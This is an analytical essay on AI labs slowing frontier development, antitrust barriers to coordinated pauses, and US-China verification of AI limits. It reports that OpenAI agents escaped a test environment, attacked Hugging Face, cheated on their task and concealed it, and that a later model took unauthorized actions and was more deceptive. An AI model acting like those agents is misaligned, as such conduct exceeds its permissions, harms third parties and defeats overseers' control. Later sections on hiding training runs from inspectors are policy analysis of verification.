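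Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it revised its safety policy and dropped an unconditional commitment to pause. The original policy, from 2023, had committed it to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safety measures fell behind. According to *Time*, Anthropic would now delay development only if its leaders thought that it was ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told the magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In the new policy Anthropic warned that if careful companies stopped, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

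A careful lab that drops out of the race does have less influence over the labs that remain, and fewer advanced models to study. But a commitment to slow down only when ahead is weak in a market where companies keep overtaking one another. If every lab adopted it, only the leader would have to slow down, and it could speed up again as soon as another lab passed it.

### OpenAI's delays in 2026

Despite these incentives, OpenAI slowed down more than once in 2026. That summer a swarm of its AI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents were trying to cheat on their assigned task, and they hid what they were doing. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) describes some of them sacrificing themselves so that the group could succeed. OpenAI also found early signs that its next model, Astra, might cross the highest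 danger threshold for hacking in its Preparedness Framework. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published on 18 August, gives both the attack and these signs as reasons for slowing down.

OpenAI stopped training its frontier models for two weeks, according to Kahn (2026). *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also moved resources to safety, and *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it introduced monitoring that needed about 20% more compute. By Scott Alexander's conversion between compute and time, a lab that needed this much extra compute for all its work would fall one to two months behind where it would otherwise have been. The monitoring could therefore delay OpenAI more than the pause did.

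OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks after its August statement, and demand was so high that the company temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). This suggests the delay did not drive many customers away. A chip shortage also makes a training pause less expensive, because a company can use some of the idle chips to serve customers.

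On 28 September OpenAI announced that it was holding back its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). OpenAI had to weigh the model's greater persistence in completing tasks, compared with its predecessor, against its tendency to do things nobody had authorized. *The Wall Street Journal* also reported that the model was more deceptive. OpenAI thus delayed the release over a problem found by its own evaluation, at a time when Google was about to release several models.

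| Company | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2022 | Release of the first Claude | About six months |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Training of frontier models | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved; GPT-6.2 Astra followed by mid-November |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Initial training of its next model | At least six weeks |

There is little evidence that OpenAI lost technical ground. On 18 November, GPT-6.2 Astra was still ahead of Google's newest model in Artificial Analysis's ranking. But the ranking doesn't measure what OpenAI would have built without the delays, or how much revenue it gave up. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company says its decision to pause training and evaluation hurt it competitively. OpenAI has reason to emphasise its sacrifices, but the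 delays probably did it some harm.

OpenAI's competitors did not visibly slow down at first. Google released four models in the seven weeks after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1, which shows that one company's restraint was not enough to slow the whole industry. The releases aren't evidence that Google sped up to take advantage, because it must have started training at least some of the models before it knew about OpenAI's decision.

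Anthropic slowed down later. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. It was also moving more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to safety projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic may have been matching OpenAI's restraint, but the two companies may also have slowed down independently, since both had seen the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei wrote in September that every frontier lab should act as if the attack had happened to it.

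Anthropic also began an experiment in which it waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making future models more capable, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, wants a law requiring a longer wait, of 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the company's offer absurdly small and compares the company to a driver lost in fog near the Grand Canyon who brakes from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour.

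Häggström assumes that a critical level of capability might be six generations of Claude away once AI is improving itself. Six waits of 14 days would add 12 weeks. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would add about 12 to 18 months, roughly the "extra year or two" that Amodei said in September could greatly reduce the risk. These delays are upper limits, because a lab can keep using its older models for research during each wait. By Amodei's standard, Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait is far too short. The difference between the two waits suggests roughly how much more a company might accept if its competitors had to do the same.

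### The race to the top

Amodei thinks that competition can make companies safer as well as more reckless. In what he calls a race to the top, a responsible company is supposed to show that a safety practice is possible and then use market pressure to make others adopt it. The term does not mean building safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI. He gives his fullest account of the idea in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

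Amodei's main example is recruitment. Many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few candidates have done this, he writes, other companies become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. Anthropic can also publish safety research for competitors to use.

Market pressure has helped spread some safety practices between companies. Anthropic published its first safety policy in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Amodei promised outside evaluators the same access to Anthropic as its employees have, and that within hours Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, endorsed the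 general direction of Amodei's essay that day. Governments also put pressure on the companies. They had asked for safety policies at international summits in 2023 and 2024, and by September 2026 the US Congress was investigating OpenAI's accident.

The safety practices that spread most easily have been those that hardly delay a company's work, such as giving evaluators access to its models. The race-to-the-top theory is less convincing for practices that require a company to slow down, because the company gains a few recruits but may lose many customers. Anthropic, the company that argues most strongly for racing to the top, provided a better test in 2023 with its most demanding commitment, a promise to pause. OpenAI included a similar commitment in its first framework. Competition later weakened these commitments, as both companies allowed themselves to do less if others did less.

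Anthropic's first large sacrifice also had a disappointing result, since it did not persuade other companies to wait. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company delayed its first version of Claude by roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the technology was. During that delay, OpenAI released ChatGPT and started the rush that Anthropic had avoided starting. The delay did not ruin Anthropic, which was on course for annual revenue of $65 billion by August 2026, according to Kahn.

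Amodei admits that the race to the top works best for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". A competitor that copies Anthropic's safety research may copy its products as well. Anthropic released Claude Code, an agent that writes software, in February 2025. OpenAI released a comparable tool in April, and Google released one in June. Competitors therefore followed the product within two to four months, compared with three to eight months for Anthropic's first safety policy. OpenAI and Google were probably working on coding agents already, and a few dates can't show how much Anthropic sped them up, but the dates do cast doubt on the assumption that safety practices spread faster than capabilities.

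Whether Anthropic has made AI safer overall depends on which of these two effects is larger, and nobody knows how the industry would have developed without it. Amodei believes the company's record supports the strategy. He says it has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. But a company that leads the market, employs thousands of people and sincerely wants to do good has strong motives to reach that conclusion.

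Karpf has this suspicion. He accepts that Amodei believes what he writes, but argues that all his proposals benefit Anthropic and that the company would revise them if they got in its way. For example, Amodei wants the government to require tests that Anthropic already runs. Karpf also doubts that the evaluators would remain independent. He expects that if they worked beside Anthropic staff who earned five times as much for similar work, they would soon apply for jobs at the company. He writes that bank supervisors have power because the government requires banks to admit them, whereas Anthropic could ask evaluators it had admitted voluntarily to leave.

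Karpf's point about evaluators is strong as long as their access is voluntary. But Amodei also asked governments to require other companies to accept them, and in November he called for compulsory testing by public agencies or outsiders they license, which goes beyond self-regulation. A rule also often suits the company that proposes it because that company already follows good practice. Karpf's other test was whether Amodei was worried enough to postpone Anthropic's listing. Amodei did not postpone it, and the training delay came eleven days after the listing.

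Other critics see a plainer commercial motive. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, reports that the investor Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei was arguing for a halt to open-source AI that would concentrate power in Anthropic. Berkowitz also reports that Elon Musk, who said that "Dario is right", rents a lot of data-centre capacity to Anthropic. These interests are a reason to look closely at each proposal, but they don't explain why Anthropic would delay its own next model, which would seem to help its competitors.

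### Why companies ask for permission to coordinate

Labs that are afraid to slow down alone could agree to slow down together, but in the United States such an agreement may be illegal. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that the Sherman Act forbids competitors from making agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most such agreements. But they usually treat agreements to fix prices or limit output as illegal whatever the reasons for them, and a joint pause has the form of an agreement to limit output.

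Even a court willing to consider companies' reasons for limiting competition might reject safety as one of them. An association of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because Congress had decided in the Sherman Act that competition was good for the public. Felstead thinks courts might be more lenient if AI threatened a catastrophe for people who had never bought it, but a company's lawyers can't count on that.

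The legal risk depends on how the companies coordinate. A lab that pauses alone in response to public pressure has made no agreement, so it faces little risk. If each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who can order any of them to pause, the arrangement is easier to defend than a formal pact to stop, which carries the most risk. The features that would make a pact trustworthy, such as inspections and penalties for breaking it, are also the best evidence that the companies made one.

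On 18 September, six days after the chief executives endorsed Amodei's essay, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. They argue that the companies agreed to slow down and so reduced the value of paid subscriptions (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The subscribers may struggle to prove an agreement, since rivals can publicly announce similar plans without agreeing to anything. They say they don't object to each company slowing down by itself or asking Congress for regulation.

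A defeat would be expensive, because courts can triple the damages in such cases. If 50 million subscribers who each paid $240 a year had lost 5% of the value of their subscriptions, the companies would owe $600 million, or $1.8 billion after tripling. Companies this large could afford that, especially if they believed the alternative was a catastrophe. The bigger problem is that a court could forbid the agreement, so no lab could rely on the others to keep it.

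Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman disagreed that the companies had to wait for one before starting work. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would let the most powerful companies in history collaborate in this way, because they might use the exemption to stifle competition. That is a real danger, since executives who meet to discuss how fast to release models could easily end up discussing prices.

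David Sacks, technology adviser to President Trump, told Anthropic and OpenAI that they could already slow down if they wanted to. He wrote that they were the frontier, so the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He also told them to stop asking the government to suspend competition law "so you can form a cartel" and to replace product liability with an approval system. In his view, lawsuits and the market already give them enough reason to be careful.

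Sacks is right about the law as it applies to one company. No statute requires Anthropic to train its next model in November, and OpenAI's delays show that a lab can stop for weeks without anyone's permission. His wording is less helpful, because the Sherman Act may forbid the two companies from agreeing not to build something. Letting a company slow down on its own also doesn't address the reason companies give for not slowing down, which is that competitors would carry on.

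Product liability would help with some of the dangers, because a company that expects to pay for the damage its models do has a reason to test them more, and so do its competitors. Amodei fears that a swarm of AI agents might cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, which a company worth $1 trillion could perhaps pay. Liability gives companies less reason to prevent the worst disasters, because no company could pay for one that killed millions of people, and nobody would be left to sue after human extinction.

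A waiver would also leave much of this unsolved. It would let the labs talk but would not require any of them to slow down, and a lab that refused to join could take the others' customers. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes shared standards under which every lab would have to show that its safeguards worked before it passed certain levels of capability. Felstead thinks the cleanest way to get something like this is for Congress to require it. Companies that obey a law are not conspiring, so they would need no exemption from Hawley, and a lab that slowed down would know that its American competitors had to slow down too.

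## Whether a rival would hold back if both sides did

An American law would not bind Chinese labs, so limiting labs in both countries would take an agreement between the two governments. As far as the public record showed in early December 2026, neither government had offered to limit its own labs if the other did the same, so nobody had tested whether China would accept such an offer.

### Amodei's plan

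In September 2026 Amodei proposed to slow AI development in three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same continuous access that employees have. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law prevented such agreements. Democracies would also try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance. He did not insist on this order. The evaluators matter to the whole plan because they would see how a lab trains its models and could confirm that it was keeping a promise to slow down.

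Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He compared research on the weaker models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 he thought researchers could learn a great deal from existing models, and he wanted them to have an extra year or two to do so.

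Bauschard (2026) explains in *The Race to What?* that Amodei thinks democracies acting alone can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects. Qi reported that Amodei told CBS News the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries chose not to slow down.

Suppose democracies lead China by eight months and an American slowdown doesn't slow China at all. Democracies could then give up eight months of progress before losing their lead. If China slowed by half as much as they did, they could give up 16 months. But Amodei also wants to stop distillation. If that lengthened the lead to 11 months but meant that an American slowdown no longer slowed China, the limit would be 11 months. On these illustrative numbers, democracies acting alone could barely gain the time he wants, and only by using up their whole lead. A coalition of democracies would also have no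 right to inspect Chinese data centres. *The limits of a coalition of democracies*, an article from the Toda Peace Institute, had already warned that a system that excluded much of the world would struggle with verification and legitimacy.

In his November essay, Amodei wrote that pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". He turned the domestic part of his plan into five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing. On China, he repeated that the United States should seek cooperation on safety while "holding the line on export controls". According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei answered worries about China by saying that America had other ways to restrain it and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei also supported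 the three chip bills that Congress was considering adding to the defence bill.

Amodei then seemed to soften his view of a pause. On 7 December, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reported that he would support one if it was part of a verifiable global freeze that included China. He still warned against the United States delaying alone. Anthropic had announced its own six-week delay a week earlier, but one company can wait that long without using up a national lead of several months.

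### How others responded

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis broadly supported Amodei's September essay. They could let evaluators into their own companies, but none of them could commit the American government to a deal with China.

American officials were less receptive. According to Qi, Bessent said that labs should answer for what they built but that staying ahead of China was important. Mills (2026) reports in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* that President Trump, when asked about regulating advanced AI, said he would "leave it exactly where it is" and described the Justice Department as the main guardrail. Yet on 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, voluntary commitments with AI companies that Amodei says recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators. The administration was therefore willing to encourage outside scrutiny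 of the labs, but not to slow them down.

An editorial in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* dismissed the essay as a "Cold War playbook" for AI, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst whom Qi interviewed, thought no American company would really slow down. "They all want others to slow down while they keep running," he said. Ma's prediction looked worse by December, after OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed some of their work. But he and the newspaper had good reason to see containment in the essay, since Amodei asked in it for both restraint and tighter limits on China's chips.

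The foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, was more careful. He condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" but also said all parties should work together on AI. He criticised Amodei's approach without ruling out talks with Washington, where Xi Jinping arrived nine days later.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments agreed at the September summit to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House announced the agreement in a fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), and China's state news agency, Xinhua, followed within hours with *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The texts match closely, except that Xinhua wrote "AI" where the White House wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI,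 which the White House said both sides had agreed to use.

Some people compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. But Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither side had explained which incidents would count or what each would tell the other. Mills reported that the American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the meeting had produced "no specific new AI developments".

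Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), but Trump gave no details. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety.

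Bessent described the most specific commitment on CNBC the next day (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Faisal's *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that both leaders had agreed AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Voice of America found no mention of this agreement in the written statements that followed the talks.

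| Subject | American record | Chinese record |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on AI, September | White House fact sheet | Xinhua report |
| Channel for AI incidents, September | White House fact sheet | Xinhua report |
| Guardrails, November | Trump's spoken remarks | Official account of the talks, which calls for keeping AI "always under human control" |
| Humans in military decisions, November | Bessent's spoken remarks | No written statement after the talks |

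A spoken commitment is easier to abandon than a written one, and the two sides may remember it differently. Bessent's version doesn't define a major military action, so it is unclear whether the term covers an air-defence system firing at incoming missiles without waiting for an operator. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the understanding would work. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi had reached a narrower understanding that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House did include that in its written account.

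None of these commitments limits how fast either country develops AI or how powerful its models may become. They show that both governments will talk about AI while competing over it. They also show that China will publish a commitment that requires it to give up little, but they are weak evidence about whether it would accept one that required a large sacrifice.

The incident channel could still be useful. Suppose a swarm of AI agents escaped from an American lab and attacked a Chinese bank. Without a quick and credible explanation, Chinese officials might conclude that the American government had ordered the attack. In *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026), which the University of Technology Sydney republished, Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du argue that both countries have an interest in containing such incidents before they spread through shared software and supply chains. The two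 countries could cooperate in this way without trusting each other or slowing down. This would reduce the harm from some accidents, but the labs would keep building more powerful systems just as quickly.

### A deal that China could accept

An agreement to slow down would also have to settle who ends up ahead. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. It concludes that the United States can get a mutual deal only if it is prepared to threaten to throttle China's AI development.

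Whether China would be stuck in second place depends on the kind of limit. Suppose American labs are eight months ahead and both sides slow to three quarters of their normal speed. Chinese labs would then need almost eleven months, rather than eight, to reach today's American level (8 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 10.7), so a speed limit preserves the American lead. Under a ceiling, nobody may build anything more powerful than the best existing model, so Chinese labs working at their normal speed would draw level in eight months.

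The United States has reason to prefer a speed limit, and China to prefer a ceiling. China has little reason to accept a limit that holds it back if it can keep racing on present terms and hopes to catch up. But if the United States threatened to leave it with far fewer chips unless it made a deal, China might accept a ceiling, or even a speed limit that let it narrow the gap gradually.

The main difficulty with this strategy is that a threat works only if the other side believes it can avoid the punishment by cooperating. After Washington's reversals on chips, Chinese planners may expect restrictions whatever they do. A supporter can reply that the two sides could exchange small concessions, so that each would lose little if the other stopped cooperating. For example, China could open one group of data centres to inspectors in return for access to a limited amount of American compute.

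Under a ceiling, the United States would have to make a sacrifice too, by giving up the lead that both parties in Congress want to protect. A government that won't give up its lead under any circumstances can't offer China a route to equality. So if China refused a speed limit, that would not show that it would refuse every deal.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and his co-authors Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that fear of attack would restrain rivals. They expect any great power to try to stop a rival from using AI to achieve dominance. It could spy on the rival and spoil its training runs with covert cyberattacks, then bomb its data centres if those methods failed. Because each side knows the other can do this, they argue, neither gains by rushing for dominance. They call this mutual assured AI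 malfunction, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and they think it already exists.

Nuclear deterrence had a clearer trigger, however, because a missile launch is unmistakable, while nobody knows which training run would bring dominance. A government might attack because of a false alarm as serious as the missile gap, with less time to correct it, or it might wait for proof until an attack could no longer help. A lab could also store copies of its model elsewhere and resume work after losing a data centre.

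Hendrycks and his co-authors don't think the threat of sabotage needs an exact trigger. They see the large-scale automation of AI research as the main danger sign, and a rival that doesn't know how far it can go has a reason to stop early. They also want governments to agree in advance how to respond to a provocation, and to keep data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. The threat could then lead to a treaty, because inspections would reassure each side more easily than sabotage.

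By late 2026, events had given this theory little support. AI was doing a growing share of the research at leading American labs, and Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement was beginning across the industry. Yet no government had publicly accused another of sabotaging a training run. China may have acted in secret, or may not yet have seen the American labs as that kind of threat. But if a government acts only when a rival is very close to dominance, its threat to act will do little to slow anyone before then.

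The same threat makes a large lead dangerous for the country that holds it. In a 2025 report that Bauschard cites, FP Analytics warned that if Beijing believed American companies were nearing AGI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. Bauschard agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he thinks an overwhelming American lead could make China think it was running out of time to act, and so provoke the conflict the lead was supposed to prevent.

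### A verified moratorium

Supporters of a moratorium want the United States and China to forbid the development of superintelligence until scientists know how to make it safe. Countries would ban training runs above a set amount of computation and place large groups of chips under inspection. Other countries would have to join, or companies could move their work to places without these rules.

The world would go without many useful AI systems for as long as the ban lasted, the United States would give up its lead, and inspectors might learn commercial or military secrets. A system that monitors the world's computers could also give governments more power over their citizens. Supporters accept these drawbacks because they think a race to superintelligence is more dangerous.

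A ban also makes cheating more attractive. A secret project with a few thousand chips can't compete while every lab is racing, but it may become the most advanced in the world once the others stop. Supporters reply that the next large advance takes so much compute that the other side would notice an attempt in time, and that missing minor violations would be acceptable. Paul Nitze, who negotiated arms treaties for the United States, set a similar standard in the 1980s, when he called a treaty verifiable if each side could detect a militarily significant violation early enough to respond.

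### What inspectors would have to check

Inspectors would need to know how many advanced chips each country has, where they are, and what they are computing. The number of new chips is easiest to establish, because very few companies can make them. Inspectors stationed at the factories in Taiwan and China could record every advanced chip that left. The INF Treaty of 1987, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles of intermediate range, is a close precedent. For 13 years American inspectors watched the gates of a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, while Soviet and then Russian inspectors watched a plant at Magna in Utah.

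A trusted server can confirm where a chip is by sending it a coded message and timing the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so a chip that replies within that time is at most about 100 kilometres away. This works only if the owner can't extract the chip's secret key and put it in another machine. Inspectors could also visit a sample of sites. If 1% of the registered chips were missing and inspectors checked 300 at random, they would find at least one missing about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95).

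Satellites can find large data centres from their construction, power lines and cooling equipment, but they can't show what the chips inside are doing. Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check this in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training. The developer would keep a record of the whole training run, and inspectors would repeat small parts of it to see whether they got the same snapshots. The inspectors would then know whether the run had stayed within the rules, without necessarily taking the finished model away.

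Reinforcement learning, a newer training method, is harder to detect because the model spends much of its time generating answers to practice problems, which from outside looks a lot like answering customers. Inspectors who watched only the traffic between chips could mistake a forbidden training run for an ordinary chatbot service. To tell the two apart, they would need to know whether the answers were going to customers or being used for training.

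People are another source of evidence. Evaluators of the kind Amodei wants could notice that researchers had disappeared from their usual projects or that records didn't match the work going on. Whistleblowers might come forward if another country promised them protection. But a treaty can't depend on somebody talking, as the long secrecy of the Soviet biological weapons programme showed.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues concluded that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI development by combining security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and information from staff. A cheater would have to defeat several largely independent methods. But engineers had not yet built or thoroughly tested much of this equipment. Governments that might want an agreement in 2028 therefore have a reason to start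 developing the devices before deciding whether to sign one.

### How large a hidden project could be

A project with 100,000 advanced chips would need 150 to 200 megawatts, if each chip and its supporting equipment use 1.5 to 2 kilowatts. That is enough to supply well over 100,000 average American homes. An operator would struggle to hide such a site from satellites and foreign intelligence services. A project with 10,000 chips would need only 15 to 20 megawatts and could pass for a factory or an ordinary data centre.

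Such a project would be slow but still useful. If each chip performed like Nvidia's H100 and ran at 40% of its peak speed, 10,000 of them would complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about nine and a half months. A lab with 300,000 would need less than ten days. Better training methods would also help the hidden project. If they cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, having a thirtieth of the chips would delay the project by about three years. A longer treaty would have to lower its limits over time or also restrict research on training methods. Such research is much harder to inspect than a data centre, because a small team can do some of it with few chips.

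The chips that already exist are a bigger problem than secret factories. China's industry ministry has reported computing power equal to roughly 2.2 million H100s. If China left 5% of that out of its declaration to inspectors, it would be hiding the equivalent of 110,000 H100s, enough for a serious project. Nanos and his colleagues estimate that there are perhaps 750,000 to 1 million smuggled Nvidia chips. Their owners would have a strong reason not to declare them if that exposed the suppliers to prosecution, so a treaty might need an amnesty. Unregistered chips would wear out and become less useful than new ones over several years, so the first years of an agreement would be the hardest to verify.

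China would face the same problem with the United States, on a larger scale. If the United States has about six times as much compute as China, as Rhodium Group estimated for the period before the 2027 scenarios, an error of 1% in its declaration would hide the equivalent of more than 130,000 H100s. American intelligence agencies also have computers that they would be reluctant to let foreign inspectors examine. Discussions of whether China would cheat seldom cover how the United States would prove its own compliance.

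The most important factor is how much a cheater can gain before the other side responds. Suppose the United States and China both stop while the United States is eight months ahead, but China secretly continues at a quarter of its normal speed. If American intelligence discovers this after a year, China has gained three months, and the United States can resume work with a five-month lead. If the two countries had started level, the same violation would put China three months ahead, so a treaty that let China catch up would need stricter inspections once it had. Recursive self-improvement would make these estimates unreliable.

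### Export controls in a deal

Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told ABC News about Beijing's difficulty with American proposals. If the United States wants China to cooperate on safety while restricting its access to compute, she asked, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" The *Qiushi* essay likewise blamed unilateral export controls for distrust between the great powers.

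The distrust has not prevented modest agreements. The September summit took place about two weeks after American agencies accused six Chinese companies of large-scale distillation, and it still produced the dialogue and the incident channel. Washington tightened its chip rules again just before the Shenzhen talks, according to BigGo Finance, and the leaders still discussed guardrails. But these steps required little trust. Inspections of data centres would require far more, and China might well see them as a way to find targets for the next round of sanctions.

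Controls give the United States leverage only if it is willing to relax them in return for something. Amodei wants to keep them while seeking cooperation, so in his plan they protect the American lead and China would gain nothing by accepting limits. This may be sensible if he expects talks to fail. But anyone who defends the controls as a way to get China to negotiate has to say what China could do to get them lifted. The AI Overwatch Act would make lifting them harder, since a president can't easily trade away a restriction that Congress has written into law.

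China also has leverage. The White House fact sheet mentioned continuing American concerns about shortages of rare earths and other critical minerals, according to The Korea Times. Lee thinks each country wants to keep the other from controlling technology it depends on. If Washington limited China's supply of chips, China could restrict minerals that American manufacturers need, and the two might bargain over trade while their labs kept developing AI.

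What the United States offers would also affect how well it could verify an agreement. Chipmaking tools would be very valuable to China, but Washington could not take them back after delivery. Chips are easier to track, though China has discouraged its companies from buying American ones. With cloud services, American suppliers can monitor how much compute a customer uses and cut off access within minutes if China breaks the agreement. China would therefore have good reason to keep building its own chips, and inspectors would have to cover those too.

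The leverage may not last, since Rhodium expects the American advantage in compute to shrink by 2030 if Chinese chip production grows quickly. If the American government were willing to trade some of its controls for verified limits on both sides, it would probably get better terms in 2027 than in 2030.
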